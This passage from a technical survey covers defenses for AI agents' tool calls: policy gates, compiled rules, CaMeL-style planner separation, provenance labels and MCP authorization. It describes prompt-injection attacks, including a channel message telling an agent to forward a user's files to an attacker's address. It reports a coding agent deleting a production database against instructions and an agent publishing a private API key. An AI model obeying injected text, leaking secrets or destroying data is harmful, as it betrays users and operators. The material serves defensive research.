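AWS's open-source sandbox, Strands Box, uses this kind of memory when it checks calls. According to Zorz (2026), in *Strands Box*, everything the agent does passes through one of four checkpoints: an interpreter for shell commands, another for Python code, a broker for MCP servers and a gateway for network traffic. The same policy engine makes the decisions for all four checkpoints, and they all write to one event history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Other rules allow an agent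 to publish code only after its tests have passed, or limit a payments service to $100 a day. In AWS's walkthrough, an agent may post three messages to Slack within ten minutes, and the fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule.

The history covers only what passes through the checkpoints. If an operator grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system enforces the grant, but the policy engine has no record of what the agent read or wrote. A rule about customer data would fail silently if somebody had granted direct access to the folder containing that data. Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who described the design, also concedes that the interpreters add a lot of code that must be correct, since a bug in them could let the agent bypass the policy.

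Strands Box was still a developer preview for Apple computers in October 2026. Its rules are written in Dogwood, a language that AWS released this year. *AWS Dogwood* (McDaniel, 2026) presents the language as a way to make an agent's permissions depend on its history. Brooker acknowledges that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write, but says that coding agents already write them well. It is therefore important to know how reliable agent-written rules are.

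### Writing the rules

An engineer can turn the shop's table into code by hand in an afternoon. An airline's policy on changes, refunds and baggage takes longer, and somebody has to revise the code whenever the policy changes. To save that labour, the engineer can have a program compile the written policy into rules once, or have a second model check each call against the policy as it arrives.

Yu and colleagues compared all three methods on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. Their compiler, NOMOS, first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block when this condition holds", choosing from a list of conditions that a person prepared. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the runs. Ordinary code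 checks every candidate against the tool descriptions. Each finished rule includes the policy sentence it came from, so an auditor can compare the two.

The checks on candidates were essential. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookups that perform it, so no conversation could have begun. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not function.

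A rule can pass those checks and still have the wrong meaning. For example, a telephone company's policy requires the agent to make sure a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler reversed this, producing a rule that forbade the request while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over old conversations that had ended well, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

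Once compiled, the rules took an average of 3 microseconds per check. The second-model checker needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations and raised the average length of a conversation from 21.3 seconds to 37.1, a 74% increase, with no clear gain in completed tasks.

| Source of the rules | Tasks solved on a single attempt | Tasks solved on all five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 39.2% | 20.0% |
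| Written by hand (16 rules) | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Compiled by a small local model (10 rules) | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Compiled by a large hosted model (14 rules) | 46.4% | 30.0% |
| Second model judging each change | 47.2% | 38.0% |

With only 50 tasks, most of these gaps could be chance. The compiled rules beat the hand-written ones on single attempts by slightly more than chance would explain, but Yu and colleagues don't rely on that result, and it would be odd to conclude that engineers write worse rules than a small model. The results depended heavily on which second model did the judging. With a local one, the share of tasks solved on all five attempts fell from 38% to 16%.

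When NOMOS checked each change, the share of changes that broke at least one clause of the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The rates without the gate depend heavily on how one reads the requirement that customers confirm each change. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, they are 36.8% for airline and 13.6% for retail. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes under the gate, because the gate blocked so many.

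In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One limits where a refund may go. A refund tool with no destination argument would have enforced that limit without a rule.

The gate also blocked some calls it should have allowed. The airline bars changes to basic-economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, and the compiled rule blocked both. A review of 109 refusals found four that were wrong for this reason and another 48 that depended on the disputed reading of "yes". The hand-written rules made the same mistake about cabins, so comparing the two sets of rules had not revealed it.

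Using a second model to check calls leads to different mistakes. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 calls, and it disagreed with their hand-written checker on 77 of them. In 30 of those, the records showed that Sonnet was factually wrong. For instance, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Most of the other disagreements were about interpretation. A model-based checker can also reverse its own decisions, as Yang and colleagues found with Claude Code's approver. Code is the better choice for limits that only require comparing two numbers.

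*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar workflow that AWS now offers as a service, in a preview that opened in December. A model drafts rules from a company's documents and logs, and software then uses mathematical logic to find rules that conflict or that would let the agent reach something it should not. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Strands Box can enforce the approved rules.

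This kind of analysis depends on the language the rules are written in. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) cites it as a reason for using Cedar, an open policy language, in NVIDIA's agent sandbox. Software can always determine how two Cedar policies compare, so a team can check whether a new version permits something the old one refused, though not whether either version matches what the company intended.

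### The evidence for enforcing at the tool boundary

Millstone and colleagues make the broadest argument for putting these checks between the model and its tools. They work at the data company Redpanda and based their prototype on its production system. An agent usually borrows a credential that already allowed too much access. A person who can open every project in a tracking system reads only the ones that matter to the job, but an agent can read all of them in a minute, using requests that the database treats as valid. The model may not follow instructions in the prompt, and a filter on the agent's final answer acts only after the model has read the secret or changed the record.

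Their experiment supports the point about timing. They ran 71 tasks against imitations of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow, with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Adding six data-handling rules to the prompt reduced the share of answers that contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model's input in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. A reviewer model that checked each message the agent wrote also made little difference, because the data had already reached the agent by then.

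In the main comparison, no protected data entered the models' input and no forbidden change went through with the boundary in place. The overall failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The improvement was 41.2 percentage points when each family of related tasks had equal weight, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

The agents also completed fewer tasks with the boundary in place: 60.9%, compared with 79.1% without it, according to a judging model. Part of this drop was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks involved a request that the policy refused or held for approval. The share of tasks completed without a leak or a forbidden change rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Neither result predicts how the agents would perform in ordinary office work, because the researchers chose tasks where the policy should intervene. Only five of the 71 should have passed through untouched, far too few to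 show how often the boundary interferes with harmless requests.

Two kinds of leak got past it. In four of 1,065 trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another, an agent couldn't see a column of addresses but was allowed to search it, and the number of matching rows revealed part of its contents. Preventing this would require limiting how many such searches an agent may run, or returning less precise counts. Millstone and colleagues tested neither.

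### Vague policies and blocked work

Some policies are too vague to write as fixed rules, and a rule precise enough to enforce may block legitimate work.

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) separates how precise a policy is from how firmly software can enforce it. Access-control software can enforce a precise policy, such as "Only administrators may delete this database," every time. For a vague policy, such as "Don't flatter the user," the best available enforcement is another model or an adjustment to the first one, and either will sometimes fail. Baracaldo accepts this for vague policies, but she objects to developers enforcing precise ones merely by asking the model to comply, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. She blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

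*NOMOS* gives some idea of how much of a real policy is vague. The compiler found candidate rules in only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's 12. Even for the confirmation clause, which requires the agent to list the details of a change before asking for a "yes", the checker could test for the "yes" but not whether the list was adequate.

Restricting tool calls can severely disrupt legitimate work. Yu and colleagues used a simple rule about where data came from to stop injected instructions from choosing where a message or file goes. The user had to have named the destination. Without an attack, the success rate fell only from 75% to 70% on AgentDojo's travel tasks, but it fell from 90.5% to 14.3% on its Slack tasks, because people often ask an agent to read something and then act on whatever it finds there. Few offices would keep a rule that made most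 of their requests fail, however many attacks it stopped. Replaying rules over past work, as NOMOS and Greenlight do, should reveal a loss that large before launch, though it doesn't show what to use instead.

The refund agent is an easier case, because most of its policy is about money and the shop has the figures. The vague part is whether the lamp arrived scratched. The shop can't check that against its database, and a model looking at the customer's photograph may get it wrong. The shop can still let the model decide for an $80 lamp, because the gate has already limited how much a wrong answer can cost.

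## Restricting actions by where the data came from

Two calls that the rules permit can still do harm together. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a case they observed at Brown University with Claude Haiku 4.5. A user asked the coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub. The file contained a private API key, a password that lets a program use somebody's account with an online service, and the agent published the key along with the project.

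Nobody attacked the agent, and it did what the user asked both times. A rule that checks each call separately would have allowed both the copy and the publication. Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed, global rule can prevent the leak only with a restriction as blunt as cutting off the network, which users would quickly disable. A rule that takes earlier calls into account, like those in Strands Box, could block all publishing once the agent has opened a file of secrets, but it would also block publishing an unrelated project the same afternoon. To avoid this, software has to determine whether the key is part of what the agent is about to publish. That requires following the data from one call to the next and keeping its provenance, the record of which sources influenced a piece of data or a proposed action.

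### A planner that never reads the data

Tracking where data came from can also defend against prompt injection without having to recognise hostile text. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model works from the user's request and chooses the actions, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so if an email contains an instruction to empty the inbox, the model can't carry it out.

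This division protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. An attacker who can't add a call to the plan may still supply a false address for a call already in it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses both problems. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

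In the design that *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes, the privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable, hidden from the privileged model. When a step requires reading, such as finding a name in an email, the program calls the quarantined model, which returns a value of a stated type. The interpreter labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

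A computed value has to keep the labels of its inputs, or an attacker's text would become trusted as soon as a program joined it to something else. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value with no marks is trusted and public. A value computed from several others carries all their marks, so combining {U} with {S} gives {U, S}. Only an explicit instruction removes a mark. *SPA* (2026), a related design, checks the combined label of all the arguments to a call, so a single untrusted argument is enough to block it.

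### One email through the interpreter

Suppose a user asks an agent to email Bob that the meeting is at 3pm, and says Bob's address is in the team's general channel. Nikolaou and colleagues use a similar plan as an example.

1. The planner sees the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes three steps: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
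2. The interpreter reads the channel and labels the messages as untrusted, because other people write them. One message falsely says that Bob has a new address, and adds that the agent should forward the user's files there.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages. It has no tools, so it cannot forward anything, and the planner never sees the instruction. But the quarantined model may well return the false address, which keeps the label of the messages it came from.
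4. The program reaches the sending step. The text came from the user and passes. The policy requires a trusted recipient, and this address came from the channel, so the interpreter refuses the call. As TechSpot notes, it can also ask the user to confirm.

Separating the models stopped the agent from forwarding the files, while the label stopped the misdirected email. The label would have stopped the email even if every message in the channel had been genuine, because a correct address from the channel carries the same label as a false one. If the user had typed Bob's address, the system would have allowed the call.

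The readers label matters when the content is private. If the user had asked the agent to send Bob a salary file, a policy could have checked that Bob was one of the file's permitted readers. The same check could also catch the published API key, since a copy would inherit the original's readers, which don't include the public on GitHub. But somebody would first have to label the configuration file as private, and the label would have to be kept on disk between two separate requests. SPA aims to solve this problem of carrying labels from one request to the next.

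### Why tools must declare their output format

CaMeL's planner writes its program before any tool has run, so it needs each result's format in advance. A line that reads the price from an order works only if the order tool returns a field with the expected name. An ordinary agent can read the result first and adapt to its format.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks left out the tools' full output formats. They added one for every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done in their own tests, and consider this a modest, one-time task. It would be a bigger task across public MCP servers, because most of their tools declare no output format, according to a count cited by Millstone and colleagues.

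Output formats solve only part of the problem. Most of the CaMeL failures in this study occurred because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. Sometimes a result shows that the job needs another step, and a fixed program can take that step only if the planner anticipated it. In other cases, a tool-using agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program carried on with the wrong figures.

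### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Yu and colleagues tested their gate. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service) and 35 attacker goals. Pairing tasks with goals from the same setting gives 949 attacked runs. The benchmark measures whether the agent completed the user's task (utility) and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

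According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow an attacker-controlled document. The other was an artefact of the scoring, which counted a hotel review quoted word for word as a successful attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the original loss of utility as comparatively modest, but reruns in 2026 found a larger loss.

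Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks to compare it with their own agent, RANDORI. They wrote RANDORI in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. RANDORI first tests its plan on an artificial bank, so that errors caused by real, untrusted data can't influence the planner when it tries again. The plan may also "endorse" a piece of untrusted data, explicitly marking it as trusted for a particular use. The table gives results for the two models they ran on both systems, with three repetitions of each task.

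| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

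With its policies on, CaMeL completed roughly half as many tasks. These percentages come from only 16 tasks, and the confidence intervals are about 20 points or more either way, so the size of the loss is uncertain. RANDORI also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which makes its advantage hard to interpret. Without endorsement, RANDORI's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%. Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss on the 21 Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed seven and another system, TypeGuard, fell from 15 to eight with its policies on. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

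The security column is weaker evidence than it seems. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call that the plan would normally never contain, so separating the planner from the data is generally enough to stop it. With the policies off, only five attacks succeeded. Recent models also resist many of these attacks without a defence. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 in Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of the benchmark. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports no successful attacks on a selection of AgentDojo's original cases, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL's utility was only 27.5%. With PromptArmor, a filter that looks for injected text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and utility was 90%. An operator might reasonably choose the filter for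 low-stakes work, though the 7.5% rate is not guaranteed to hold against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Checking the plan before it runs

When a plan is written in advance, software can inspect it before the agent acts. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, turns the plan into a model of every path the program could take and checks each path against the rules. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path to the planner, which can try again before the agent calls any tools.

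This also allows rules about what must eventually happen. For example, a security team could require any plan that opens an incident ticket to later resolve or escalate it. CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they can't naturally express that rule. In a test of such rules, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had designed the test around rules that CaMeL can't handle.

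On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, run without attacks, CaMeLoT and CaMeL agreed on 59 of the 75 where the plan otherwise worked. Both blocked 17 of the 97. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL had information that exists only when the program runs. For example, a calendar entry may be trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if a guest did, and the agent has to open the entry to find out who wrote it. CaMeLoT treats such uncertain sources as untrusted and leaves all checks on who may read the data to CaMeL.

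### Passing work to another agent

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent included text from a database in a request to a second agent. Both agents used CaMeL, but the second treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the database text as a trusted instruction.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, splits each request into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of values hidden from the receiving planner. The values keep their labels when they pass between agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from older models such as GPT-4.1, for which the rates were 36.1%, 0.5% and 0.0%. The researchers configured no data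 policies, so these figures measure only how well the plan was protected.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL agents had an average completion rate 21.6 percentage points lower than unprotected agents. The gap was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average. Stronger models seem better at writing plans that anticipate what the data will contain, so the gap between protected and unprotected agents may continue to shrink.

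### Rules over a graph of past events

Rebuilding an agent around a fixed plan is a large change. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which leaves the agent's loop alone and records what happens around it. FORGE represents each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with arrows to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates rules over that graph.

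In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document that contains an injected instruction. The agent then reads an internal file and tries to email an outside address. One line of Datalog, a language for logical rules, blocks the email: `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`. It denies any action that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules pass the `Tainted` and `HasSecret` properties along the arrows, however many steps lie between the document and the email.

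That rule would not have stopped the Brown University leak, because no untrusted input was involved. A rule without the condition about untrusted input would have stopped the leak if somebody had marked the configuration file as sensitive. But it would also block many legitimate emails. Palumbo and colleagues describe a more practical rule in another case study, where a coding agent may not push code to GitHub until a scanner has checked every recent edit for secrets. The scanner could find the key even if nobody had labelled the file.

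FORGE's graph conservatively records a model's output as depending on every message in its input, whether or not the model used it. *Kairos* (2026) describes tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem, and notes that coarse labels end up on much of what an agent produces. *Sightline* (2026) calls these excess labels "label creep" and tries to reduce them by estimating which inputs affected a call. It let through none of 34 attack calls under a policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels. It kept the right labels on almost all attack-related inputs, but a wrongly removed label can let an attack through.

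The choice of rule greatly affects how much work the agent gets done. Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results as a basic defence.

| Added protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Allowlist of tools chosen for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential calls after any untrusted input | 33.2% | 0.6% |
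| FORGE, checking each action and its arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The policy in the last row checks whether the user requested the action and whether its destination comes from an acceptable source. It stopped about as many attacks as the blanket rule and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks, though still a quarter fewer than without FORGE. Excluding blocked attempts, the remaining attacks affected the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

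### PACE's check at the last moment

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some decisions have to wait until just before a call runs. For example, a third-party email add-on might have code that always calls the same sending function, and written instructions that tell the model how to compose the message. One version of the instructions might use a fixed template, while another asks the model to include a password. The code is identical in both versions, so reviewing it can't tell them apart. Just before the call, software can examine the actual message alongside the user's request and the record of what the agent has read.

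PACE makes two checks at that moment. The path check builds a graph linking untrusted or protected data to the call's effect, then finds the lowest-weight set of links whose removal would separate them. In practice, this usually means blocking the call. The authority check lists the call's concrete effects and compares them with a permission derived only from the user's request, which sets limits on things such as the resource, arguments and budget.

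Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Its task completion rate was at most three points below that of an undefended agent, and on some benchmarks it was higher. The table gives the AgentDojo results for the group of attacks that was most successful against each system.

| Model | Attack success: undefended / CaMeL / PACE | Utility: undefended / CaMeL / PACE |
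|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 0.3% / 0.0% | 62.6% / 35.1% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 28.1% / 5.1% | 75.7% / 60.0% / 75.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% / 36.1% / 8.1% | 73.8% / 57.0% / 72.1% |

CaMeL's attack rates here are far above those in the other papers. This may be partly because Li and colleagues report rates for the worst group of attacks and study hostile text that reaches the planner itself, for example through tool descriptions, which CaMeL trusts. The undefended rates are just as far above the zero that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5. It is therefore safer to compare rates within one paper than across papers.

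The three-point loss of utility holds only for the complete benchmarks, and it was measured on a version of PACE without the full certified guarantee. Li and colleagues describe a certified version in which the final action must satisfy both checks, but the version they tested can restore a call blocked by the path check if the authority check approves it. Restoring these calls keeps the agent useful. In a separate test on 1,167 cases, the path check alone cut AgentDojo utility from 76.8% to 13.6%, and the full system brought it back to 67.2%, still nearly ten points below where it started. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, utility halved from 66.7% to 33.3%.

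An automated search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

### How much security by design guarantees

CaMeL's separation guarantees that text from a tool can't add a step to the plan. That text can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes and what values go into a permitted call. Garby and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for their calculus. If two runs differ only in their secrets, an outsider sees the same distribution of results, apart from differences in whether the run finishes. The leak through that exception is at most the average of the two runs' chances of never finishing. The proofs are machine-checked and cover every program in the language, including programs that a model writes.

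Such proofs matter because label tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could miss a dependency when secret data decided which branch of a plan ran, and that it did not track labels in its loop for retrying failed plans. Multi-CaMeL misses the same dependencies, as its developers acknowledge.

Even with a proof about the interpreter, the operator must still label sources correctly and place checks on every sensitive tool. FORGE's guarantee likewise holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action, records influences faithfully and has a policy that matches what people want. The guarantee doesn't cover code that opens a network connection by a route FORGE doesn't monitor, or effects that a tool doesn't disclose. For example, Adam and colleagues describe a file-writing tool that also sends usage statistics elsewhere, which a label on the tool's declared result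 would not cover.

CaMeL also assumes that the user is trustworthy, but the shop's users may be attackers. If a customer's message went to the planner, the customer could control the plan. Since every refund follows much the same steps, the shop could instead write the plan itself and send the message only to the quarantined model. That model would only pick a reason from the refund tool's short list, and the other details would come from the shop's records. Garby and colleagues allow a program to endorse a choice from such a list because an attacker can influence so little. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or two bits for a list of four reasons.

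No short list exists when the user tells the agent to follow a document. In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The user had authorised the agent to act on whatever the file contained. The label correctly recorded that the payment details came from the file, but details from a genuine bill would have had the same label. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked the forged payment, but it could not have paid a genuine bill either. For such tasks, the bank can restrict payments to accounts the user has saved, or show the user the payee and the amount before any money moves.

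## Verifying the caller and the tool

All the checks described so far can fail if either end of a connection is an impostor. The refund server must verify which program is calling, on whose behalf and with what rights. The harness must check that the tool it is about to call is the one somebody approved. A label that marks a price as coming from the shop's order server is wrong if another server answered in its place.

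Many operators don't check callers at all. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,973 live servers found through search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without credentials, and 29% accepted a fixed token or key. The remaining 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names and addresses.

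*Exposed by Design* (2026) reported that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. That count includes both open servers and servers with fixed tokens. By the same definition, Zhou and colleagues' figure would be about 70%. The hosting company's defaults may matter more than the care of individual developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers among those hosted by Smithery, which puts OAuth in front of every server. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, but that is only seven servers.

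### How a client gets permission

Suppose an employee who reviews the shop's disputed refunds uses a desktop assistant. The assistant connects for the first time to the shop's order server and a parcel company's tracking server.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, sets the current rules for such connections and defines three roles. The client, here the assistant, asks for access and presents a token. The MCP server offers the tools and checks the token. The authorization server signs the user in, asks for consent and issues the token. It may belong to a different company from the MCP server. Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only connections over the web. A server running on the user's own machine should get its credentials from its local environment.

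1. The assistant calls the order server without a token. The server refuses, and points the assistant to a document that names the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The assistant fetches the chosen authorization server's description of itself and records its identifier, known as the issuer.
3. The assistant opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. Its request says which program is asking and which MCP server the token is for. It also includes the hash of a random secret, a technique called PKCE.
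4. The employee signs in and agrees that the assistant may read orders and record refunds. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, along with its own issuer identifier.
5. The assistant compares that identifier with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the earlier hash and returns an access token.
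6. The assistant includes the token in every request. Each time, the order server checks that the token is current, names this server and covers the operation.

If the employee had granted only read access, a refund request would fail at the last step. The server's reply would name the missing permission, and the assistant could ask the employee to grant it. These permissions, called scopes, usually cover kinds of operation rather than amounts, so the policy gate still has to check a $600 refund against the price of the lamp.

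### What each binding prevents

The parcel company could be dishonest, or an intruder could control its systems. Several rules in the specification tie one part of the exchange to another, and each prevents a different mix-up.

| The rule ties | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A token to one server | The tracking server uses the token it received from the assistant to issue refunds at the order server | The order server sees that the token names another server and refuses it |
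| A sign-in response to its issuer | While signing in to the parcel company, the assistant receives a code from the shop's authorization server and sends it to the parcel company | The issuers differ, so the assistant stops before sending the code |
| A client's credentials to their issuer | The order server's metadata starts naming a different authorization server, and the assistant offers it the password for the old one | The assistant has no credentials for the new issuer, so it registers again or reports an error |
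| A client's identifier to a web address | Another program registers under the assistant's name and has codes sent to its own website | The authorization server consults the assistant's published list of return addresses and refuses |
| A code to the program that requested it | A program that intercepts the code exchanges it for a token | The program does not have the random secret, so the exchange fails |

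The danger in the top row arises when both MCP servers accept tokens from the same authorization server, as they might within one company. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls this confusion the most common exploit in production but gives no figures. The specification also forbids an MCP server to pass on a client's token, so if the order server needs a payment service, it must obtain a separate token for it.

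Issuer validation became mandatory in July. According to Duende Software (2026), which sells identity software, the mix-up is possible when a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers consider it a greater risk for MCP than for OAuth generally, because one MCP client typically connects to many servers. The random secret doesn't prevent the mix-up, since the assistant would send it to the parcel company along with the code.

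This protection still has a gap because authorization servers should include their issuer identifier but don't yet have to. If a response lacks the identifier and the server hasn't declared in its description that it sends one, the client may proceed. The maintainers expect a later version to make the identifier mandatory. The comparison also depends on the recorded issuer being genuine, so under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), a client must reject a description fetched from one issuer's address that names a different issuer. Model Context Protocol's proposal rejected the alternative of a separate return address for each issuer, partly because a client's published document is static and cannot list every issuer.

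That published document replaces dynamic registration, in which a client sends its name and return addresses to an authorization server and receives an identifier. The older method suits programs with no prior connection, but it lets an unknown party supply the details. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers that supported it and found at least one flaw in every server, including flaws in the registration process in 96.6% of them. The sample excluded servers that required manual registration, so it doesn't represent OAuth servers in general, and the study predates the July rules.

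Under the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the client's identifier is instead a secure web address, such as one on the assistant developer's site. When needed, the authorization server fetches the document at that address, which gives the client's name and permitted return addresses. An impostor can copy the name but can't change a document on somebody else's domain.

This identifies the program's publisher but doesn't prove that a particular copy of the program is making the request. Desktop programs often receive codes at a local address on the user's computer, where another program may be listening. The published document can't prevent this impersonation, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) tells authorization servers to display the return address's hostname and recommends an extra warning for local addresses. Dynamic registration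 remains available for older systems. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the July changes apply long-established OAuth practices to agents. Companies can therefore use identity systems and staff they already have. Adoption will still take time. When the specification came out, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support was still rolling out across its products.

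### Tokens that work only with a key

MCP's access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If a token for the order server ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log can use it until it expires. Naming one server in the token prevents its use on other servers, but a thief can still use it on that one. The specification calls for secure storage and recommends short-lived tokens, but its security page does not mention tokens tied to a key.

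DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth extension, ties a token to a key held by the client. The client creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. With each request, the client sends a short statement signed with the private key. The statement contains the request's HTTP method and URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server that receives the request checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token. A thief who copies only the token can't produce a new statement, because signing one requires the private key.

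A stolen token is then much less useful, but the client will still sign a bad refund request prompted by injected text. An intruder who takes over the computer may also be able to use the key, even if hardware prevents copying. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the token and key in a separate process that the agent cannot read.

Agents also visit ordinary websites where they have no token. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, lets a program identify itself there. The program selects parts of its web request, such as the method, the address and certain headers, and writes them as text in a fixed format. It signs this text and adds the signature and a key identifier to the request. The website looks up the public key, rebuilds the same text and checks the signature. The signature protects the request's body only if the signed parts include a hash of the body,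 so a website that accepts orders this way should require that hash.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses this standard to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots. An agent signs the merchant's domain, the path of the page, a creation time, an expiry time, a nonce and a tag indicating whether it is browsing or paying. A merchant can therefore reject a signature that was made for another shop or that it has already seen. The signature shows which registered agent sent the request, but not whether that agent is behaving well. Proving that the user approved a particular purchase requires a separate signed statement.

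### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can have its own account or act through its user's. Anthropic's engineers describe the choice as unsettled and suggest the answer may be a blend of the two.

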